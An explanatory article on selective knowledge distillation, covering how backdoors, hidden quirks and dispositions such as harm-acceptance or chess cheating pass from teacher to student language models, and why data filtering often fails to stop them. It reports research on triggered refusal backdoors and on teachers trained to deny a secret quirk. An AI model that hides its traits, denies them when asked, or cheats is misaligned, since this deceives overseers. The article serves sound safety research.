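# Selective distillation: using a teacher model's internal representations to choose what a smaller model inherits

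## How distillation works and what choosing its contents would mean

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the behaviour of another, usually larger network, the teacher. When both are language models, each takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, a model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A student can therefore copy the teacher's text, its probabilities, or some of the computation that produces them.

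*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and usual form. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's output probabilities, it made 74.

Developers usually distil a large model because it is slow and needs a lot of memory, while a good student runs faster, needs less memory and keeps much of the performance. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) adds that small models can run locally, for privacy or security, and are easier to update. Developers also distil to merge models. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes combining the skills of seven specialist teachers in one student. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation from specialists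 entirely replaces a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Distillation also appeals to developers because it can take less computation than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who found that distillation took a small model to 74.4% on a mathematics contest in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

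None of these motives requires the student to copy everything. A teacher that solves maths problems well may also refuse dangerous requests, flatter its users or favour one company's products. These behaviours include both capabilities (skills) and traits (tendencies), and the standard training signal does not distinguish between them.

### The distillation losses

For each token *i* a language model computes a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Write $v_i$ for the teacher's logits and $z_i$ for the student's. Logit distillation divides both by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

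$$p_i=\frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},\qquad L=T^2\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower its average over the positions in a text. A temperature above 1 flattens both distributions, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that result, which matters when the developer also trains the student on correct answers.

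Take the text "The cat sat on the", a vocabulary of three tokens, and some invented logits.

| Token | Teacher logit | Student logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.844 | 0.665 | 0.629 |
| sofa | 2 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.042 | 0.245 | 0.140 |
| moon | 0 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.231 |

At $T=2$ the three terms of the sum are 0.038, 0.136 and −0.085, which add up to 0.089. Multiplying by $T^2=4$ gives a loss of 0.356. The gradient for each student logit is $T(q_i-p_i)$, which is −0.07 for "mat", −0.21 for "sofa" and +0.28 for "moon". Training moves the logits against the gradient, so it raises "sofa", lowers "moon" and slightly raises "mat". At $T=1$ these corrections are about a third as large.

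Both models would nearly always write "mat", but they assign different probabilities to the alternatives. Hinton and colleagues argue that these probabilities contain much of what a teacher has learned. In their example, a good classifier will very rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will still do so far more often than it mistakes the BMW for a carrot.

Sequence distillation discards the probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and then trained the student on those translations as if they were ordinary data. The loss is $-\log q(\hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's text. If that text contains "mat", the loss in the example is 0.17, and the update lowers the probabilities of both "sofa" and "moon", although the student's probability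 for "sofa" is already too low. The text conveys the right proportion only over many samples, about twelve in a hundred of which contain "sofa". Instead of sampling, Kim and Rush used the translation that a search procedure ranked highest. That translation held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English, and their much smaller student still roughly matched the teacher.

A student that trains only on text it didn't write gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write while the teacher scores each token. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) found in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that it improved their students about twice as much as the older methods did on summarisation, translation and arithmetic. The simplest version needs one number per token, the teacher's log-probability minus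 the student's. If the student writes "moon", that number is −1.97, so training makes "moon" less likely.

A single score gives little information about which token should have come instead. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that pushing one token down lifts the logits of the others in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. In the example, "mat" gets twenty times the lift of "sofa", although "sofa" is the token the student underrates. Using the full distribution avoids this problem but requires more engineering. DeepSeek-V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the engineering its developers needed to use all of them. The developers justified this choice by the instability of single-token estimates. The Motif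 3 team used the single score, although it could also have used the full distribution.

The direction of the divergence also partly determines what the student leaves behind, whether or not the developer intends it. The loss above is the forward KL, which penalises a student for assigning low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. On-policy methods often use the reverse KL, which swaps $p$ and $q$ and penalises the student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues note that when a student is too small to fit the whole distribution, the reverse KL concentrates it on the teacher's most likely outputs and reduces variety.

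Feature matching adds a loss on the teacher's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations*, Aguilar, Ling and colleagues (2019) distilled BERT, a twelve-layer language model, into six layers. One of their losses compares attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on every other. The other is $1-\cos(h_T,h_S)$, where $h_T$ and $h_S$ are activation vectors from paired layers. On a small test of logical entailment, the student scored 62.5% with output probabilities alone and 67.2% with the attention loss added. Adding the cosine loss instead lowered the score to 57.0%, so training on the teacher's internals does not always produce a better student.

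| Method | What the student receives | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence distillation | Text the teacher wrote | Its text |
| On-policy distillation, one score per token | A score for each token the student wrote | Log-probabilities for text written elsewhere |
| Logit distillation | The probability of every token, along a fixed text | Full output probabilities |
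| On-policy distillation, full vocabulary | The probability of every token, along the student's own text | Full output probabilities for text written elsewhere |
| Feature matching | Activations at chosen layers, usually with probabilities as well | Its weights |

Logits matter more for passing on a behaviour in some cases than in others. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tested a backdoor that made a teacher refuse whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Students from the Qwen family refused on the trigger 95% of the time after full distillation, 62% after training on the teacher's text alone, and about 10% after training on the same prompts without a teacher. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), training on text transferred little of a similar backdoor, while training on logits transferred substantially more. The results may differ because of how often the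 trigger appears in the student's training data, which *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* identifies as one of the deciding factors. Withholding the logits is therefore a weak filter, and subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it, makes it weaker still.

### What there is to select inside a model

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. At each layer and token, the stream is a vector. In the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model that researchers still use for this kind of work, the vector has 768 numbers.

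Interpretability researchers often find that a concept or trait corresponds to a direction in this space. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction and $h$ is the activation, $h\cdot d$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding a positive multiple of $d$ to the activation strengthens the concept, and a vector used this way is called a steering vector. Replacing $h$ with $h-(h\cdot d)\,d$ removes the activation's component along $d$, which is one form of ablation. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, though the model may not use it.

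Feature directions can interfere with one another because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions and their directions overlap. For example, if features A, B and C lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, an activation that contains only A, at strength 1, has a reading of −0.5 along B. Ablating B to remove that feature also lowers the reading along A from 1 to 0.75. Entanglement is the general name for this condition, in which changing the representation of one behaviour also changes another.

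A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to separate features that overlap in a model's activations. It learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will make sense to a person. A circuit is a set of components, such as heads and MLPs, that together carry out one identifiable computation. A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". Researchers find circuits by ablating components and by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test whether the answer changes.

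### The task, and three meanings of "dropped"

In selective distillation, a developer chooses which of a teacher model's behaviours a student model should inherit. For example, the developer might want the student to keep the teacher's mathematical skill and refusal of dangerous requests, but not its flattery or a planted backdoor.

The behaviours to keep and the behaviours to drop each need a baseline. For those to keep, it is the teacher's own performance or what a student of that size can reach. For those to drop, a student trained on the same data without exposure to the teacher is often a better baseline than zero. The Qwen students without a teacher still refused on the trigger about one time in ten, and a selection method can't fairly be blamed for those refusals.

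"Dropped" can mean at least three things, and a student may satisfy one of them and fail the others.

The weakest is that the student does not show the behaviour on ordinary inputs. A developer can check this by running the student on a broad set of prompts, but a student with a backdoor easily passes because ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger.

A stronger meaning is that brief fine-tuning cannot recover the behaviour. Hinton and colleagues gave an early example of how a small adjustment can bring out abilities that a student does not show. They distilled a digit classifier using only images of 7s and 8s, and the student misclassified 47.3% of the full test set. Lowering two numbers in its output layer, the biases for 7 and 8, cut the error rate to 13.2%. The student had already learned most of what it needed for the other eight digits from the teacher's probabilities. The same can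 happen with language models. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned one on a mixture of company documents and chat, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the earlier version of the same model then raised the score to 83%.

That last experiment also shows why recovery is hard to interpret. The earlier model was there to teach the behaviour again, so the repair could be fresh learning. Some behaviours are quick to learn even without a teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Llama and Gemma students with no teacher acquired a backdoor from 150 poisoned examples, and limited the behaviour to inputs containing the trigger almost as well as the distilled students did. A relearning test briefly fine-tunes a student on the removed behaviour and measures how quickly it returns. The test therefore needs a control that never had the behaviour, to show whether the student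 relearns it faster than the control learns it.

The strictest meaning is that the behaviour is no longer represented inside the student. Evidence for this comes from probes, sparse autoencoders and ablation, and it is always partly negative, because a probe that finds nothing may just be a poor probe. Even if the representation is absent, the behaviour may still come back quickly, as the backdoor learned from 150 examples shows. For some traits absence would be a mistake, since a student that refuses to help with poisons has to represent that a request concerns poisons.

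The meaning a developer needs depends on how the student is released. "Not shown" may be enough if users can only send it prompts and the tests cover the prompts that matter. If the developer publishes the weights, the relevant standard is "not recoverable", because anyone can then fine-tune the student.

### Why matching outputs leaves the inside open

The losses on text and probabilities constrain only the student's outputs, and many internal arrangements give the same outputs. Suppose a network applies a matrix $W_1$ and then a matrix $W_2$, with nothing in between. For any invertible matrix $R$, replacing them with $RW_1$ and $W_2R^{-1}$ can change the intermediate activations but leaves every output, and therefore any loss on the outputs, unchanged.

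*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. An open-ended evolutionary search produced the first, which computes the colour of each pixel from its coordinates. The second learned to draw the same picture by ordinary gradient descent. Since the picture shows the first network's output for every possible input, this training amounts to distillation with complete coverage. The two networks' outputs matched, but their intern representations differed. The evolved network kept separate aspects of the image largely separate, while the trained one split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ones together. These are toy networks, and it remains a hypothesis that large language models share the problem, but the example shows that even complete output data need not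 determine a network's internals.

In real distillation the student is also smaller than the teacher. DistilGPT-2 has six layers to GPT-2's twelve, so it lacks room for much of the teacher's machinery. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how the two models continue a series of numbers, which both do with confidence. One MLP in the student did the work of two in the teacher, and the student depended more on individual components. Ablating the attention head that detects numerals reduced the margin for the right answer by 88% in the student and 33% in the teacher. They found that a 4-billion-parameter student of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was also more fragile than its teacher, though the gap was smaller.

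*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examines two other circuits in the same GPT-2 pair. One compares years. The student rebuilt this circuit's key head in layer 4, rather than layer 9 as in the teacher, and kept about 88% of the performance. The other circuit handles sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. GPT-2 picks the right name 94.8% of the time, but DistilGPT-2 does so only 35.2% of the time, worse than a coin toss, even though it still writes fluent text.

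Measures of internal similarity can also miss such a failure. Haskins and Adams report an internal alignment of 0.92 out of 1 for the same two models on this task, but their figures imply that the student, on average, scores the wrong name higher than the right one.

A direction or circuit that a researcher has found in the teacher may be in a different place in the student, merged with something else, or missing. A developer who wants a particular mechanism to carry over has to train for it explicitly, as *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes, or look for it again in the student.

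Using the teacher's internals to guide distillation also requires access to its weights, because a developer has to run the model to read its activations. Companies distilling their own models have this access, as does anyone using a teacher with published weights. A developer who only receives text from the teacher can choose prompts and filter answers, but cannot probe the teacher, ablate its directions or match its features. Whoever trains the student has access to the student's weights, so they can still use methods that work on the student's side when the teacher is closed.

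## Measuring what a student inherits when nothing is selected

Before choosing what a student inherits, a developer needs to know what it inherits by default. The basic way to measure this is to train two students in the same way from the same starting weights, one with a teacher that has the behaviour in question and the other with a teacher that doesn't. The difference between the two students is what the teacher passed on.

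These results are not very intuitive. A preference can pass through data that seems unrelated to it, and a backdoor that works almost perfectly in the teacher can be completely absent from the student.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported, in *Subliminal Learning*, that one language model can pass a preference for an animal to another through lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the same procedure. They tell the teacher that it loves cats, have it continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. A student built on the same base model then trains on the remaining sequences without being told that it loves cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

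Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it for only four animals. It did not occur when the teacher and student had different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

The choice of test questions affects how much transfer a researcher sees. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding everyday requests such as "Tell me a short story" to the direct questions. Many of the paper's student models gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in unrelated answers.

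### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues offered a partial explanation, a theorem about one small gradient step. Let the teacher and student share the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher move a small distance to $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta_T$. The student now tries to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Write $J$ for the matrix that records how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta_T$. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the student's first step is

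$$\Delta_S=\eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\varepsilon\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards loving cats, the student's step will not raise that loss, to a first approximation. The size of the effect depends on $J$, and the student learns nothing if the change does not affect the teacher's outputs on the chosen inputs.

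Shared starting weights matter because a unit can affect the same output differently in different networks. Suppose a unit feeds two outputs, A and B, each with weight 1. Training the teacher to raise A increases the unit's value, which also raises B. If a student with the same starting weights learns to match the teacher's B, its unit's value increases too, which raises A without any training on A. In a network with different starting weights, the unit might feed A with weight −1, so learning to match B would lower A.

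*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has extra outputs that play no part in the teacher's training. They change only because they share the network's inner layers with the digit outputs. The student sees images of random noise and learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Without training on any digits, their students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

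The theorem covers a single step, but real training takes many, so Kitkana and Arora measured the overlap between the gradient the student followed and the gradient that would have improved its digit reading. The gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but their overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A tiny, persistent overlap can therefore account for the whole effect, at least in a network this small. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that as the teacher moves further from the starting point it shares with the student, its signal at first becomes clearer, but the student may stably recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

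### The dispute over LoRA

Most experiments on open language models have used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions it can have. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, with little at very low or very high ones. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Neither transferred under full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and they concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which explains the effect as the student acquiring a single steering vector, also found no transfer under full fine-tuning.

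Nief and colleagues found that whether a student shows an inherited trait can also depend on the system prompt, a standing instruction that usually precedes a chat model's conversation. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When asked about favourite animals, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tests under only one prompt could miss this kind of trait.

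Feng and colleagues traced the inverted U to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Extra training steps alone did not have this effect. Higher-rank students that went through 10,000 sequences forty times still acquired less of the preference than those that went through 25,800 sequences twice.

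These figures are close to a ceiling because Feng and colleagues report each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. Other evidence also suggests that the effect doesn't require LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer by fully fine-tuning Pythia-160M, a small open model, with the simplest form of gradient descent. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students based on Qwen3-VL acquired nearly as much of the trait at rank 256 as at rank 8, and fully fine-tuned students still showed some preference for cats.

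A null result from a small experiment therefore gives little reassurance to a developer who trains all of a student's weights. Full fine-tuning needs far more data than low-rank LoRA to transfer the preference, but commercial distillation often uses a great deal of data. Keeping the student close to its original weights does not prevent the transfer either. When Feng and colleagues penalised large weight changes, students at rank 256 went from barely acquiring the preference to acquiring it about as strongly as students at rank 8. They suggest that a loosely constrained student can memorise a small dataset, while a constrained one has to fit all of it with a simple change, which may be a preference for cats.

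### Correct answers to ordinary questions

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a trait also passes through correct answers to ordinary questions, a more typical kind of distillation data than number sequences. They trained two variants of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, one towards accepting a risk of harm to people and the other towards avoiding it. They then tested both on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation has to choose between its objective and people's safety. The variants differed by 31 percentage points in harm avoidance, the share of ManagerBench scenarios in which the model avoids the harmful option, but hardly at all in general knowledge.

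The teachers then answered questions in science, technology and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every teacher variant, including a neutral control, had answered it correctly at least once. The students therefore saw the same questions whichever teacher they learned from, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The three students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. None shared a base model with the teacher, and two came from companies other than the teacher's.

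All three students generally got better at the knowledge questions, and their harm avoidance moved towards their teacher's. The table gives results for the two students with the largest differences and for a later on-policy experiment.

| Teacher variant | Teacher's own harm avoidance | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on text | Granite, trained on text | Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | Granite, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
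| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Unmodified | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% | 35.8% | 42.5% |

With training on text, the gap between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions was 28 points for the Qwen student and 23 for Granite, so the students picked up most of the teachers' 31-point gap from correct answers to unrelated questions. Two ways of cleaning the data failed to remove the effect: leaving out the tokens on which the teachers disagreed, which weakened it, and having another model rewrite the answers.

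Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also chose the efficient option less often in scenarios where no person was at risk, so the trait that passed was not simply greater caution. The students showed no consistent pattern on tests of compliance with harmful requests, but the teachers had not differed significantly on those tests either. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a difference in refusals would have passed. It also doesn't settle whether the results hold under full fine-tuning, because the students, like those in most subliminal learning experiments, were adapters, which are small additions to a base model's weights.

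The same procedure with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher gave weaker results. Ministral-8B still followed its teacher, but less closely. The Qwen student followed only partly, and the Granite students barely differed from one another. The two Mistral variants differed by 27 points in harm avoidance, almost as much as the Qwen variants, so the size of that gap doesn't explain the weaker transfer. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

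In the on-policy experiment, the students wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions and a Qwen3-32B teacher only scored the tokens. The gap between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions was 7 points for the Qwen student and 9 for Granite. A student can therefore take on part of a teacher's disposition without training on any text the teacher wrote. The gap was smaller than when students trained on the teacher's text, but the two experiments also used different questions and training, so the comparison does not show that on-policy distillation is safer.

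### Benchmark knowledge and triggered refusal

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* compares two properties over the same four channels. Some of its teachers had trained on benchmark questions. Others had a refusal backdoor, which worked at least 99% of the time with the trigger that transferred best. The students learned from either number sequences or ordinary questions and answers, using either the teacher's text or its logits, which makes four channels. Each dataset had 3,000 examples. Before distillation, the students refused less than 1% of the time when given the trigger. The table averages the results over four students, two Qwen and two Gemma models.

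| Channel | Change on GPQA (points) | Change on ARC-Challenge (points) | Refusal on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, text | +3.2 | +2.4 | 1.1% |
| Number sequences, logits | +1.9 | +1.9 | 5.0% |
| Ordinary questions, text | +4.8 | +3.2 | 1.1% |
| Ordinary questions, logits | +4.8 | +2.5 | 57.5% |

The teachers had trained on the test questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so an improvement on it means that leaked answers passed to the student. An improvement on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, reflects a real skill because the teachers had trained on a separate set.

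Some of the improvement could come from the extra training alone, so the researchers also distilled the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, from a clean teacher that had not been trained on the benchmark. On GPQA, number sequences from the clean teacher raised the student's score by 2.0 points, and those from the benchmark-trained teacher raised it by 3.5. The difference is about three questions on a test of 198, and most results come from a single training run. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is much stronger. The student scored 47.4% with the clean teacher's numbers and 56.3% with the benchmark-trained teacher's. The Gemma students improved little on this test, perhaps because their scores were already high.

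The backdoor barely transferred through text, but it transferred to every student through logits on ordinary questions, even though the students had seen no examples of the backdoor in use. With the trigger that transferred best, the refusal rate was 85.5% in Gemma-4B and 69.0% in Qwen3-1.7B. It was lower in the smaller students, at 56.5% in Gemma-2B and 19.0% in Qwen3-0.6B. The average over all four triggers was 31%.

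The researchers almost missed this result. The teachers always refused with the same sentence, and the standard way to score such a backdoor is to search for that sentence. Every student scored zero on that measure, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students worded their refusals differently. The transfer showed up only when another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

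### The teacher's mistakes

A student also inherits its teacher's errors. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, measured how often a student agrees with its teacher, separating the cases the teacher gets right from those it gets wrong. They compared distilled students with two kinds of control, one trained on the correct labels without a teacher and the other trained with a "teacher" that gave every answer equal probability.

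The effect was largest in Nano-GPT, a six-layer model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare. When training relied mainly on the teacher, distillation raised agreement with the teacher's errors by about 10 percentage points and agreement with its correct predictions by about 2. The imbalance also appeared in image and audio models wherever distillation passed on a substantial amount from the teacher.

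The loss function helps explain why. Suppose the loss gives weight $\alpha$ to matching the teacher and $1-\alpha$ to matching the correct answers, at a temperature of 1. For a wrong token $k$, the gradient on the student's logit is $q_k-\alpha p_k$, where $q_k$ and $p_k$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Training stops lowering the token's probability once $q_k=\alpha p_k$. If the teacher gives a wrong token a probability of 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the student settles at 0.45, whereas training on the correct answers alone would push it towards zero.

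Part of the imbalance may reflect how much room there was for agreement to increase, because a control trained on the correct labels already agrees with the teacher on much of what the teacher gets right. The distilled Nano-GPT students were slightly more accurate than the controls, so the inherited errors did not make them less accurate overall.

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran a more direct test by planting a mistake in the teacher. They trained it on text in which "tha" replaced every "the", then distilled it into students that also trained on the original text. On the test prompts, students without a teacher wrote "tha" 106 times on average and "the" 665 times. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, distilled students wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times, close to the teacher's own figures. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the teacher had no visible effect.

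### What predicts transfer

One predictor of whether a student inherits a property is how broadly that property changes the teacher's outputs. Training on a benchmark seems to shift the teacher's probabilities in many contexts, including number sequences, whereas a backdoor changes them little until its trigger appears. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* suggests this is why the two properties behaved so differently.

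A student can still inherit a narrow property if it trains on enough data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French under one condition and in English otherwise. They trained students to match its probabilities on 90,000 number sequences. These students answered in French 23.5% of the time when the condition held and never when it did not. Training on text alone also worked but took far more data. A student trained on 4.5 million sequences gave no French answers until it had seen about 3.4 million, and it peaked at 17.0%. The four-channel comparison used only 3,000 examples, so its near-zero results for text may be due as much to the small dataset as to the channel.

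The effect was larger when the teacher had a broader disposition. Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat in a chess environment and left it active while the teacher wrote number sequences. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Whether a student inherits a skill can depend on whether it trains on the teacher's probabilities or on its text. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, which its base model could not have learned to do earlier. Students then trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The predictions of a student trained on the probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher, while those of a student trained on the text explained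 none. Training on text did strengthen a skill the student already had, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

A teacher's token probabilities can also reveal a trait directly. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, the students' text did not mention the teacher's favourite animal, but the teacher placed words related to that animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as an unmodified model did. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. So in logit distillation, filtering the text for a trait leaves much of the signal in place.

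A shared base makes transfer through numbers much stronger but is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues counted the students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter counting did not pass from a Qwen teacher to a student from the Nemotron family, even though the training data was ordinary text.

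Tang and Yen's results show that a trait can still pass between model families through ordinary text. This may be because word choices have much the same meaning in any language model, while a link between a number and an animal may be specific to one set of weights. Feng and colleagues describe a related case where filtered answers to everyday instructions transfer a preference from one model family to another. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which human readers could often identify.

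The student has to be measured directly, because the strength of a trait in the teacher doesn't reliably predict how much of it the student acquires. In on-policy distillation, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues also took the documents that had given the teacher its preference and moved the relevant statements from the end of each document to the beginning. The teacher was about as biased as before, but its students acquired much less of the preference.

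## Controlling inheritance through the training data alone

A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a student can change the training data or the loss without examining either model's activations. Most methods of this kind take little work, and several can be used with a teacher the developer can only prompt. A method guided by internal representations needs more access and more work, so it has to get better results to be worth using.

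### Filtering out visible signs

The easiest option is to delete examples in which the trait is visible. This is worth doing because such examples teach the trait directly, but it leaves in place any effect the trait had on the wording of the other examples.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested how much of a teacher's preference a student can pick up from wording alone. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded paraphrases that contained related keywords or that another model judged unfaithful, then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When the teacher loved dolphins, the student named the dolphin 19 percentage points more often than a neutral teacher's student did. The difference was 11 points for eagles and under 4 points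 for three other animals. The content of the sentences made little difference. When a dolphin-loving teacher faithfully paraphrased insults to dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports the same kind of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, with a preference for tigers.

Filtering also failed against more complex behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B as teachers, each trained to have a secret quirk and to deny it when asked. Students trained on the teachers' answers to everyday requests admitted to the quirk more often than the teachers did, and deleting every answer that displayed the quirk made no significant difference. One teacher becomes more peppy as a conversation goes on, which a single answer cannot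 show, but its students still admitted to this in over 80% of answers when asked directly.

### Rewriting, repeating and diluting the data

Another model can rewrite the data to remove the teacher's wording. Prasanna and colleagues compared several versions of this on one task. A Qwen3 teacher, told to love owls, wolves or elephants, answered 16,000 requests, of which 60% were ordinary chat and 40% olympiad maths problems. The researchers filtered the answers by keyword and with a judge model, then used them to train Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than the teacher but weaker at maths.

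| Change to the filtered data | Names the teacher's animal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% |
| Student rewrites the questions | 22% | 78% |
| Student rewrites the answers a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Student rewrites whole answers | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 examples repeated 16 times, no rewriting | 2% | About the same as with no change |

Rewriting whole answers nearly removed the preference but also removed much of the maths, partly because the student shortened long solutions. Training repeatedly on a small sample worked much better for the same total amount of training. This result fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that many passes over a small dataset transfer less than a few passes over a large one. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student trained repeatedly on the same answers memorises their wording instead of learning the signal behind it.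 They are unsure whether this would hold for traits more complex than a favourite animal.

Tang and Yen tried rewriting the answers of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers described earlier. They had each of their three student models paraphrase the answers before any distillation, and kept only questions whose answers were still correct. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student was still more harm-avoiding than the harm-accepting teacher's student, but the size of the gap varied. For the Granite student, the gap was 23 points with the original answers, 22 when Qwen2.5-7B rewrote them, 15 when Ministral did and 7 when Granite itself did.

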